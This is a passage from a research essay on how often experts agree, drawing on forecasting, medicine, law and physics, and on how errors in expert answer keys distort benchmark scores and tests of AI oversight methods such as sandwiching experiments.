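| CO₂ captured directly from the air in 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants could earn money for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few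 years.

The choice of participants may also explain part of the gap. Readers who discussed the announcement pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Question wording can matter even more. When a companion survey asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. The effect on specialists is unknown but probably smaller.

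Once questions resolve, researchers can compare the two groups' accuracy without asking either to judge the other. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The event in the Olympiad question happened, so the specialists' 8.6% forecast scores (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The specialists were a little closer than the superforecasters on the Olympiad question but further off on carbon capture.

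Across the 38 questions resolved so far, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. More accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The accuracy scores therefore do not yet show which group's forecasts for 2100 to trust.

In its 2023 follow-up project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had moved from 25% to 20% among the worried and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The project also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together, but one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The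 sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

Scoring also lets us compare people with AI systems on questions whose answers nobody could have looked up. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best AI bots, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

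### What should be done

Experts can agree on the facts and still recommend different policies. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. The economists gave opinions on policy proposals, estimated quantities relevant to those proposals, and answered questions about values, such as how to weigh efficiency against equality. Their positions on policy were more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

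Only one of the 13 policy proposals, a higher gasoline tax, produced a strong consensus, according to extracts in the Overcoming Bias post *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts*. The post also quotes an earlier survey of health economists, who largely agreed about what determines health and health spending but split over policy. Their few factual disagreements did not seem to explain the split.

This is fairly strong evidence that research alone won't produce agreement on policy, but it doesn't show that facts are irrelevant. An economist's estimates may be noisy or may leave out the quantity that matters most to the decision, and either would weaken the link between estimates and policy. Values might also influence the estimates. The economists were too sure of their estimates. On most questions, 30% to 40% of their 95% confidence intervals did not contain the group's average estimate.

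Economists can agree about a policy's effects but disagree about whether they want it. Gordon and Dahl found that economists on the Booth panel don't form camps, and that statements with implications for redistribution were not significantly more likely to divide them. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a reply to their paper, cites a survey that asked economics professors directly about government intervention. In that survey, 49.3% opposed raising the minimum wage, and on several questions Democratic voters gave very different answers from Republican voters.

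Democrats and Republicans may also read the evidence differently, so party differences don't prove that values cause the disagreement. Fuchs and colleagues asked about estimates and values separately, which makes their surveys better evidence on this point.

Conversely, people who disagree about the facts sometimes want the same policy. One sceptic in the 2023 project on AI risk thought the response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. A panel's agreement on a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that its members agree on the facts behind it.

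### Comparing policy with medicine

Few studies of policy experts report kappa. Surveys of economists report the share who chose each answer, or an entropy score. Most expert datasets in political science report an average and a standard deviation, as Marquardt and Pemstein note, and forecasting tournaments report median probabilities and accuracy scores. These measures can't be compared directly with the kappas from the DSM-5 trials, so these studies don't show whether economists agree more or less than psychiatrists do.

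Two members of the Booth panel gave the same answer an estimated 55% to 70% of the time. How much of that agreement would be expected by chance depends on how often the consensus was "agree" rather than "disagree", which Gordon and Dahl's totals don't show. Kappa was between 0.31 and 0.54 if the consensus was "agree" half the time, and between 0 and 0.34 if it was always "agree". The possible values therefore range from no agreement beyond chance to clearly more than the 0.36 to 0.38 estimated for physicians in HealthBench. Booth publishes each economist's answers, so a researcher could calculate a single figure.

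For V-Dem, kappa would depend heavily on which countries a researcher chose. All but one of the experts on Canada rated it free from political killings in every year since 1900, so percent agreement for Canada would be very high but kappa would be close to zero.

Kappa can be used on forecasts only if the probabilities are first sorted into categories, which can hide disagreement. A specialist who puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% and a superforecaster who puts it at 1% would both answer "no" if asked whether humanity will die out by then, and would count as agreeing. A coefficient for numerical scores, such as the ICC, avoids that problem but requires choosing how to measure the distance between forecasts. The gap between 1% and 6% is smaller than the gap between 50% and 60% in percentage points, but much larger as a ratio.

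## Why do experts agree more on some tasks than on others?

You can't predict how often two experts will agree from their field alone. The table below compares agreement figures from science, medicine and law, converted to kappa where possible. "Blind" experts gave their own answer before seeing anyone else's. "Separate" experts also worked independently, but judged an answer that an AI had already written.

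| Experts and task | Options | Published measure | How they answered | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists: is the final answer right? | 2 | Pairwise agreement | Separate | 93% | 0.85 |
| Physicists: is there an error in the reasoning? | 2 | Pairwise agreement | Separate | 86% | 0.72 |
| Physicists: which step is the first wrong one? | Number of steps | Pairwise agreement | Separate | 43% | 0.33 |
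| Chemists: which feature explains the effect? | 4 | Vote counts | Blind | 55% | 0.40 |
| Chemists: why did the AI get it wrong? | 3 | Share classified alike | Separate | 96.5% | 0.94 |
| Conference committees: accept the paper? (2021) | 2 | Decision counts | Blind | 77% | 0.34 |
| Pathologists: breast biopsy diagnosis | 4 | Diagnosis counts | Blind | 72% | 0.61 |
| Cervix experts: type of transformation zone | 3 | Kappa | Blind | 55% | 0.31 |
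| Psychiatric doctors: diagnosis from a written case | 30 | Krippendorff's alpha | Blind | 55% | 0.48 (alpha) |
| Clinicians in Houston: depression, after an interview | 2 | Kappa | Blind | 65% | 0.25 |
| Physicians: does AI health advice meet a criterion? | 2 | Disagreement rate | Separate | 78% | 0.36–0.38 |
| US judges: send the offender to prison? | 2 | Ranked sentences | Blind | 68–78% | 0.3–0.55 |
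| Equally strict Canadian judges: arguable refugee case? | 2 | Modelled disagreement | Never on the same case | 87% | 0.35–0.45 |

The chemists choosing an explanation and the physicians marking health advice are not necessarily equally reliable, even though their kappas are almost the same. If their mistakes are random, experts need 72% accuracy to reach a kappa of 0.40 on a question with four equally common answers, and 82% on a balanced yes/no question. The physicians' kappa also falls to about 0.25 once differences between criteria are removed, while chemists working within their own specialties might reach 0.85.

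Several other comparisons are unreliable. The pathologists all looked at the same slide, whereas each Houston clinician interviewed the patient separately and may have heard a different story. The conference figure measures agreement between whole committees, and single reviewers agree less. The range for the sentencing judges is too wide to rank them against the physicians, and the figure for the refugee judges depends on a statistical model's assumptions.

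The first three rows are the safest to compare, because the same six annotators marked the same 18 solutions in each. Their kappa fell from 0.85 to 0.33 when the question changed.

### Things and behaviour

Researchers who studied decision-making found that experts made biased and flawed judgments, while cognitive scientists found them better than novices at nearly everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both were right about the experts they had studied. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists had studied people whose subject matter stays the same, such as physicists.

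In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, traits, thinking skills and strategies. Tasks favour competence when they concern things rather than behaviour, are repetitive and predictable, can be broken into parts, and come with feedback and decision aids.

Pathologists judging tissue agreed far more than clinicians diagnosing depression. Breaking a task into parts seems to increase agreement. Structured interviews, which use set questions, produced much closer agreement on depression than ordinary interviews did.

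Experts don't always agree more about things than about behaviour. Photographs of a cervix and written derivations are both fixed objects, yet kappa was only 0.31 for the photographs and 0.33 for the first wrong step in a derivation. Kappa was 0.69 in Houston for PTSD, which clinicians diagnose from what patients say and do.

Shanteau was also trying to explain competence rather than agreement. One of the characteristics he considers favourable to competence is that experts agree about what they are looking at. That is a reasonable condition for competence, but it can't explain why experts agree.

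### When the evidence points the same way

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain agreement more precisely by treating an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, or cues, plus random error. The cues might be two test results that a doctor combines. Agreement depends on how similarly two experts weigh the cues, how much error they make, and whether the cues tend to support the same conclusion.

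Suppose one doctor gives a weight of a to the first test and 1 − a to the second, and a colleague does the reverse. If the test results have a correlation of ρ across patients, the model gives this correlation between the doctors' opinions:

r = [2a(1 − a) + ρ(a² + (1 − a)²)] / {[a² + (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − a)ρ](1 + δ)}

Here δ is the variance of each doctor's random error divided by the variance their opinions would have without error. When a is 0.8, the doctors have nearly opposite priorities. If δ is zero and the test results are unrelated, their opinions correlate at 0.47. If the test results instead correlate at 0.8, the opinions correlate at 0.92, although neither doctor has changed their method. Raising δ to 0.25 lowers these two figures to 0.38 and 0.74.

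Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between cues usually affects agreement more than how similarly experts weight them. This could explain why pathologists agree about invasive cancer but not about atypia. If a slide shows many signs of cancer, it hardly matters which sign a pathologist weights most heavily. On a borderline slide the signs conflict, so the same differences in weighting change the diagnosis.

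They tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who estimated the value of real but unnamed players from four or five statistics.

| Group | Number of statistics | Correlation between statistics | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model correctly ranked the four groups by how much their members agreed. But it used weights and error rates estimated from the participants' own judgments, which made the prediction easier. The correlation between statistics could not have predicted this order by itself, because group 2 agreed more than group 1 even though its statistics were less correlated. Each group also had only three to five people.

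The model shows why experts can agree closely without much skill. Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which economic forecasts correlated at 0.82 to 0.96. Forecasters who rely on the same few indicators tend to make similar forecasts, whether or not those indicators predict anything.

### Learning from feedback

Experts could also come to agree because they learn the same things from experience. Kahneman and Klein (2009) started from rival traditions, one stressing the biases in expert intuition and the other its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is predictable and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler connect these two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, noting that experience can't provide accurate feedback on an unpredictable task.

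Weather forecasting meets both conditions, since forecasters find out within days whether they were right. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate and that forecasters agreed closely. Differences between the two tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters.

Medicine is harder to classify. According to a later review, *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, Kahneman and Klein thought intuitive judgments in medicine had "fairly high validity". But doctors get far more feedback in radiology than in psychiatry.

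If feedback creates agreement, experts should agree more as they gain experience, but mainly in jobs that give them feedback. The evidence loosely fits this. Pathologists who saw many breast cases matched the reference diagnosis somewhat more often than those who saw few. Experience made no significant difference to agreement among psychiatric doctors reading written cases, and experienced judges disagreed about sentences as much as newer ones did.

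Without feedback, experts can also agree on wrong judgments, including about which of them is the most expert. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops for 123 people working in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their subject. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings correlated at 0.85 overall, even though in some workshops most participants were strangers who had only been briefly introduced.

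These ratings were poor predictors of who would do well. Within workshops, the correlation between a person's status and the error in their first answers ranged from −0.39 to 0.22, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that higher-status people were more accurate. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and 5 to 10 questions, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18, which suggests that status has some predictive value, but not much.

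Uneven feedback, where experts see the results of some decisions but not others, might even cause them to disagree. A radiologist who orders a biopsy learns whether a spot was cancer, for instance, while one who leaves it alone may not. *Experts learn to disagree*, a modelling study, finds that people who start out in the same position can develop diverging opinions under these conditions. The result comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show how much real disagreement arises this way.

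Feedback can't be the whole explanation. The Houston clinicians presumably got as little feedback about PTSD as about depression, yet they agreed much more about PTSD. After a few days' training in structured interviews, psychologists and students agreed closely about depression. Experts who follow the same rules can agree without feedback, but they need feedback to learn whether the rules lead to the right answer.

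### Three kinds of noise

Experts usually agree with their own earlier judgments more than with their colleagues'. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) found this in wine judging and in all six comparison fields: medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. Wine judges agreed less than the other experts, both with themselves and with each other, but individuals varied widely in every field.

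The gap between the two kinds of agreement helps show where disagreement comes from. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in professional judgment into three parts. Level noise occurs when some people are stricter overall than others. Pattern noise occurs when people react differently to particular cases. Occasion noise occurs when one person judges the same case differently at different times.

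Suppose, with invented marks, that two doctors each mark two AI replies out of 100, and mark them again a month later:

| | First mark | Second mark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A, reply 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Doctor A, reply 2 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Doctor B, reply 1 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Doctor B, reply 2 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

The average of all eight marks is 60, and their variance is 250. It breaks down as follows:

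- Reply 1 averages 70 and reply 2 averages 50. Each is 10 points from 60, so differences between the replies contribute 10² = 100.
- Doctor A averages 65 and doctor B averages 55. Each is 5 points from 60, so level noise contributes 5² = 25.
- If nothing else mattered, doctor A would give reply 1 a mark of 60 + 10 + 5 = 75, but A's average for it is 85. The other three averages are also 10 points away from what this sum predicts, so pattern noise contributes 10² = 100.
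- Every mark is 5 points from that doctor's own average for that reply, so occasion noise contributes 5² = 25.

Noise therefore makes up 150 of the 250, and two-thirds of that noise is pattern noise. Adjusting for doctor A's generosity would remove only a sixth of the noise. If each doctor had marked each reply only once, nobody could have separated pattern noise from occasion noise.

The mix of level, pattern and occasion noise differs greatly between tasks, even within one profession. If American asylum judges hear similar cases, the wide gaps between their grant rates are level noise. The judges in the sentencing experiment showed more pattern or occasion noise, as did the Norwegian grant reviewers, whose differences in strictness explained little of their disagreement.

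Occasion noise seems to matter most for pathologists reading breast biopsies, who disagreed with themselves about three-quarters as often as with one another.

### What lies behind physicians' disagreement?

Borgohain and Mariathas used these categories to analyse the physicians' marks in HealthBench. Their statistical model divides the variation in marks between the physician, the criterion and everything else:

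| Source | Share of variation in marks |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means level noise was slight. Seven physicians were unusually strict, lenient or variable by the researchers' test, and removing their marks lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case. If one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, and every physician agrees on this, the 81.8% still includes the difference between the two replies.

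The rate of disagreement gives a better estimate. When two people mark the same case as met (1) or not met (0), the chance that they disagree is twice the variance they don't share. About 22% of pairs disagreed, so the unshared variance is about 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% leaves a little under 60% for pattern and occasion noise. The other 22 points or so of the 81.8% come from differences between replies that physicians saw in the same way.

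Without repeat marks, nobody can tell how much of this was occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20% to 40% of the 81.8%, because pathologists in one study repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. But atypia was the hardest category in that study, and pathologists repeated about 79% of their diagnoses overall.

In a separate exercise, physicians labelled the uncertainty in some of the conversations as "reducible" if it came from missing context or ambiguous wording, and "irreducible" if it came from real medical ambiguity.

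| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of disagreement by the odds in conversations without uncertainty. The odds are 28.0 to 72.0, or 0.39, with reducible uncertainty and 13.2 to 86.8, or 0.15, without uncertainty. A second set of labels gave a similar result. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases that lacked enough context and 25.8% of cases that had enough.

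Medical ambiguity made no difference to agreement, possibly because the physicians were marking replies rather than choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear. The result therefore doesn't show that doctors agree about ambiguous medical questions.

It also doesn't prove that supplying the missing facts would reduce disagreement, because nobody added those facts to the same conversations and had physicians mark the replies again. The comparison didn't adjust for which criteria physicians applied. Criteria about seeking context produced more disagreement than any other group of criteria. If physicians applied them more often to conversations with missing context, that could account for some of the difference.

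The uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude from this that much of the disagreement is structural, but the low percentage is weak support for that conclusion. With two physicians per case, the outcome is nearly always a yes or no (either they disagree or they don't), and most of the variation in such an outcome is chance. Even if every case in the table had exactly its group's disagreement rate, leaving nothing for other factors to explain, the labels would still explain only about 3%. The same problem affects the other factors they tested, such as the criterion, which explained 4% to 7%.

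So a factor can double the rate of disagreement and still look unimportant by this measure. Attempts to predict disagreement from the text failed more clearly. A model using numerical representations of the conversation, reply and criterion identified disputed cases no better than chance, and one using simple features such as length did only slightly better.

### Is the field or the task the better guide?

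Comparing the same experts on different questions helps show how much the question affects agreement. The physics annotators' kappa fell by 0.52 when the question changed, and the Houston clinicians' kappa differed by 0.44 between PTSD and depression. The two Ugandan pathologists also repeated their own diagnoses far more reliably than their own grades of the same cancers.

Agreement tends to vary much less across fields on the same task than across tasks in the same field. Bornmann and colleagues found no difference in agreement between disciplines among journal reviewers, and Hesselberg and colleagues found only a small one among Norwegian grant reviewers, though both had limited evidence for this comparison.

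Within medicine, HealthBench allows comparisons both between specialties and between groups of criteria. Disagreement was 20.8% on family medicine questions, 24.1% on emergency medicine and 25.0% on ophthalmology. A language model had assigned the questions to 26 specialties, and Borgohain and Mariathas found no significant difference between any two of them after correcting for the number of comparisons. Across groups of criteria, disagreement ranged from 19.2% to 30.0%.

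The task is therefore a better guide to agreement than the field. Field still matters indirectly, because it affects which tasks experts face. Physicists can often check an answer by calculation, while judges rarely have a comparable check for a disputed asylum claim. Physicists might well agree more on a random sample of physics questions than judges do on a random sample of legal disputes, even if members of each group agree with one another equally often when they review a grant proposal.

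Agreement on the same task can vary widely from place to place. In the DSM-5 trials, clinicians agreed far more about bipolar I disorder at the Mayo Clinic than in San Antonio, although both sites used the same criteria and checklist. The patients and clinicians differed, and a clinic with more borderline patients will have more disagreement however carefully its doctors work. Clearer rules and fuller information can reduce disagreement about some of those patients, but others will remain close to the line between two diagnoses.

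## What does expert disagreement do to a test of oversight?

An oversight test treats one reference answer to each item as correct, and that answer usually comes from an expert. If two experts answer a yes/no question differently and the question has a right answer, one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate therefore gives a rough idea of how many reference answers are wrong, and so of how far we can trust the test's scores.

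### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two experts each get a share p of yes/no items right, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Experts who are 90% accurate agree on 82% of items, and experts who are 80% accurate agree on 68%. Solving for p turns an agreement rate into an estimate of accuracy:

p = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement − 1)

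Pairs of physicians in HealthBench agreed on about 78% of their marks for AI health advice. By this formula, each physician would be right 87% of the time, so an answer key made from one physician's marks would be wrong in 13% of cases. Physicians who were right only 13% of the time would agree just as often, so the estimate also assumes that experts are right more than half the time.

It is probably too generous, because experts tend to go wrong on the same items. If j is the share of items that both experts get wrong, then

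agreement = 1 − 2(1 − p) + 2j

Suppose two experts are each 80% accurate on items with two possible answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of items. If half of each expert's mistakes are on items the other also gets wrong, both will be wrong on 10% of items, and they will agree on 80%. Anyone who assumed independent mistakes would conclude from that 80% agreement that the experts were each 89% accurate. If the experts made all the same mistakes, they would always agree but still be wrong on 20% of items.

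Mistakes can coincide because some items are harder than others. Experts who are always right on half of the items and 60% accurate on the other half have an average accuracy of 80%, but they agree on 76% of items, instead of the 68% expected if they were 80% accurate on every item. Shared training can make mistakes coincide more often. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree closely when the cues they rely on tend to point the same way, and if those cues are misleading, the experts will be wrong together. Complementary specialties have the opposite effect, because experts who make mistakes on different items agree less often than their accuracy would suggest.

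*Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) could measure experts' shared mistakes directly because it had better evidence than the experts did. It used chest X-rays from 50 patients with laboratory-confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with normal CT scans. Ten chest radiologists read the X-rays separately to create expert answer keys. Ten other radiologists then took the test and found an average of 66% of the cancers unaided.

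If the experts were individually about as good as those readers and missed cancers independently, a majority vote of three should have found 74% of the cancers, and a majority vote of nine 85%. The votes actually found 65% and 68%. Adding experts hardly helped because they missed the same cancers. Eight of the 50 tumours were not visible on the X-ray, and bones or organs partly hid many others.

### The shrinking gap between two methods

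Most oversight experiments compare two methods, such as supervisors working with and without an AI assistant. Suppose a supervisor gets a share a of yes/no items right, and the answer key is wrong on a share e that has nothing to do with the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor earns a point by being right where the key is right, or wrong where the key is wrong:

measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

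The first e is the same for both methods, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. If 15% of the reference answers are wrong, the measured gap is 70% of the true one. Methods with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score 71% and 64%, and a perfect supervisor would score 85%.

A smaller gap between two methods takes more items to detect. If researchers try both on the same 1,000 items, method A alone might be right on 200 and method B alone on 100, with both giving the same answer on the other 700. If 15% of the answer key is wrong, it wrongly credits B with 30 of A's 200 items and A with 15 of B's 100, so A's lead falls from 100 items to 70. The methods still differ on 300 items, so the result is about as noisy as before. To have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage at the usual significance level, researchers would need about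 470 items instead of 230.

An error rate of 15% is realistic. Experts disputed 15.4% of the public answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), according to Phan and colleagues, although a disputed answer is not always wrong. Most HLE questions ask for a short answer rather than a yes or no. With many possible answers, a supervisor who is wrong will rarely match a wrong answer in the key by luck, so the gap would shrink only to about 85% of its true size.

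Errors in the answer key distort scores much more for rare categories. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* works through an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive. The classifier labels 80% of each group correctly, and the key labels 90% correctly. The key therefore labels 90 negatives as positive, as many as the true positives it labels correctly. Scored against this key, the classifier's overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 74%, but the share of positives it appears to find falls from 80% to 50%. If the positives were dangerous pieces of advice, a supervisor that caught 80% of them would appear to miss half.

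Random mistakes in an answer key usually leave the better method ahead. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether language models can write code that meets given limits on running time and memory, found very few changes in model rankings even with about 15% of its labels corrupted. It attributes this to every model being scored against the same bad labels, so that their effect largely cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The difference between two models' scores varied by 0.57 points across repeated corruptions of a shared key, compared with 1.52 points when each model had its own bad labels. This is a good argument that shared mistakes add less noise to the comparison, but they still shrink the gap between the models.

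Labeling mistakes in real tests are often not random. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the labels of POPE, which tests whether AI models report objects that are not in a picture, and found that wrong labels were unevenly spread between the "yes" and "no" items. Correcting them and removing ambiguous items moved some models to the bottom of the ranking. In one version of the test, wrong labels had caused about half of the models' false sightings to be scored as correct.

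### When the supervisor and the key make the same mistakes

A supervisor who shares the key's mistakes gets credit for them. Let s be the supervisor's error rate and j the share of items on which both the supervisor and the key are wrong. On yes/no items,

measured score = 1 − s − e + 2j

True accuracy is 1 − s, so the test overstates a supervisor's accuracy whenever j is more than half of e, meaning that the supervisor is wrong on more than half of the items that the key has wrong. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives an equivalent relationship for AI classifiers.

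This can reverse a comparison between two oversight methods. In the invented example below, the answer key is wrong on 15% of items. Method A's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, while method B leads supervisors into most of the key's mistakes.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Items on which supervisor and key are both wrong | 3% | 12% |
| Measured score | 71% | 84% |
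| Score after correcting for a 15% error rate | 80% | 99% |

The last row reverses the earlier formula by subtracting e from the score and dividing by 1 − 2e. This recovers method A's accuracy exactly but increases the error for method B. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several published corrections in simulations, and all performed poorly when the test and the reference made related mistakes.

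Medical tests have the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of true cases and the reference test detects only 50%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured detection rate is still 80%. The measured rate rises to 96% if the tests' results in sick patients have a correlation of 0.4.

A 2021 commentary by Chen, Mermel and Liu, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, showed that when reference labels are 70% reproducible, an AI's agreement with them can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The formula gives the same range if the AI and the reference labels are each wrong on 30% of items. They match on 40% of items if they are never wrong on the same item, and on 100% if they always make the same mistakes.

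More capable models may be more likely to share an answer key's mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Removing the wrong labels left one of the main model rankings unchanged. But on the photographs whose labels reviewers had corrected, smaller models tended to outperform larger ones. One explanation is that the larger models had learned the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

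The chest X-ray study shows how expert disagreement can affect a test of AI assistance. The ten readers interpreted the X-rays alone and then, a month later, with an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Huh and colleagues scored the readings twice, once against the confirmed diagnoses and once against the majority vote of seven experts.

| Reference | Cancers found, without and with AI | Normal X-rays passed, without and with AI |
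|---|---|---|
| Confirmed diagnosis | 66.4% → 72.8% | 94.2% → 97.7% |
| Majority of seven experts | 83.8% → 86.6% | 87.9% → 87.3% |

The AI raised accuracy by about 5 points when measured against the confirmed diagnoses. The experts' key was wrong on about 16% of the X-rays. If those mistakes had been independent, they would have reduced the measured gain to 3.4 points. The published figures imply a gain of only about 0.6 points against the experts' key.

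The AI helped most where the experts had been wrong. The same figures imply that readers working alone missed about 70% of the cancers the experts had missed, while readers with the AI missed under 60%. Each extra cancer they found with the AI counted as a false alarm under the experts' answer key. If an oversight method helped people notice what experts overlook, any test scored by experts would likewise count those finds as errors.

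A more careful panel would not have solved this, because the experts and the readers looked at the same X-rays. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, distinguishes a reference's accuracy from its independence. An answer key that experts draw up from the same images the readers see is not independent, even if it is mostly right. Oversight tests run a similar risk when supervisors rely on a model that learned from the same textbooks as the experts who wrote the answer key.

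### Keeping only the items experts agree on

Many test makers handle doubtful answers with an agreement filter, which keeps an item only if enough experts agree on its answer. This works well when experts make mistakes independently. If two experts are each right on 90% of yes/no items, they agree on 82% of them, and only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But if half of each expert's mistakes coincide, 5.6% of the agreed answers are wrong, and these mistakes are hard to find because both experts gave the same answer.

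The votes that Chen and colleagues published for *ChemExplain* show how stricter filters would affect a real test. Eight chemists answered 600 of the test's 1,180 questions without the source paper.

| Chemists who must choose the reference answer | Questions kept | GPT-5.4's accuracy | Average chemist's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 600 (100%) | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| At least 5 of 8 | 564 (94%) | 77.8% | 74.9% |
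| At least 6 of 8 | 360 (60%) | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| At least 7 of 8 | 150 (25%) | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| All 8 | 50 (8.3%) | 90.0% | 100% |

On the full set of 600 questions, GPT-5.4 is more accurate than the average chemist. The two are level on questions where at least six of the eight chemists agree, and the model is 10 points behind where all eight agree. Stricter filters keep easier questions, so the model and the chemists both become more accurate, but the chemists improve faster because the filter selects questions on which they agree. A sandwiching experiment needs experts who outperform the model, and a strict filter can create that lead even though the chemists' knowledge hasn't changed.

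Clear cases also make AI systems in medicine look better than they are. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* scored one system against several references. The first reference, based mainly on CT scans, identified 618 people with abnormalities that needed follow-up. Radiologists could see 405 of these abnormalities on the X-rays, but only 227 clearly. The system's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, was 0.77 against the first reference and 0.87 when only the clearly visible abnormalities counted.

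### What a filter removes

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench disagreed more about borderline replies than about very good or very bad ones. They measured a reply's quality by its pass rate, the share of physicians' marks that were "met". Disagreement was 1.9% among replies with a pass rate above 94% and 38.5% among those with a pass rate below half.

As they point out, this result is partly built into the measures. The same marks determine both quality and disagreement, so a case that splits two physicians automatically has a pass rate of 50%. When they left the case in question out of the quality measure, the relationship was weaker but still clear, explaining 3.0% of the variation in disagreement instead of 8.3%. The evidence is also stronger for good replies than for bad ones. The 38.5% comes from the lowest group they report, so it doesn't show that physicians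 agree about clearly bad replies.

Dropping every pair of HealthBench marks on which two physicians disagreed would discard about 48% of the "not met" marks, which record faults, but only 14% of the "met" marks. Supervisors tested on the remaining cases would have fewer faults to find, and two physicians would have agreed on each one.

A test can also exclude disputed material before any expert votes. HLE's submission rules prohibit open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, and require specific answers that experts in the field accept. This rules out most of the judgements on which experts in other fields disagree, such as whether a paper deserves publication or how long a prison sentence should be. The rule was still hard to enforce. In their first audit, Phan and colleagues looked for common faults that included open-ended formats, and they acknowledge that frontier research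 is hard to turn into questions with a single verifiable answer.

Oversight matters most on the questions that a test excludes because experts disagree about them. When experts can readily agree on an answer, they can also check an AI's work fairly easily. An oversight method that works on questions with agreed answers may still fail when a supervisor has to weigh conflicting evidence, and a test without disputed questions can't detect that failure.

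### The case for filtering

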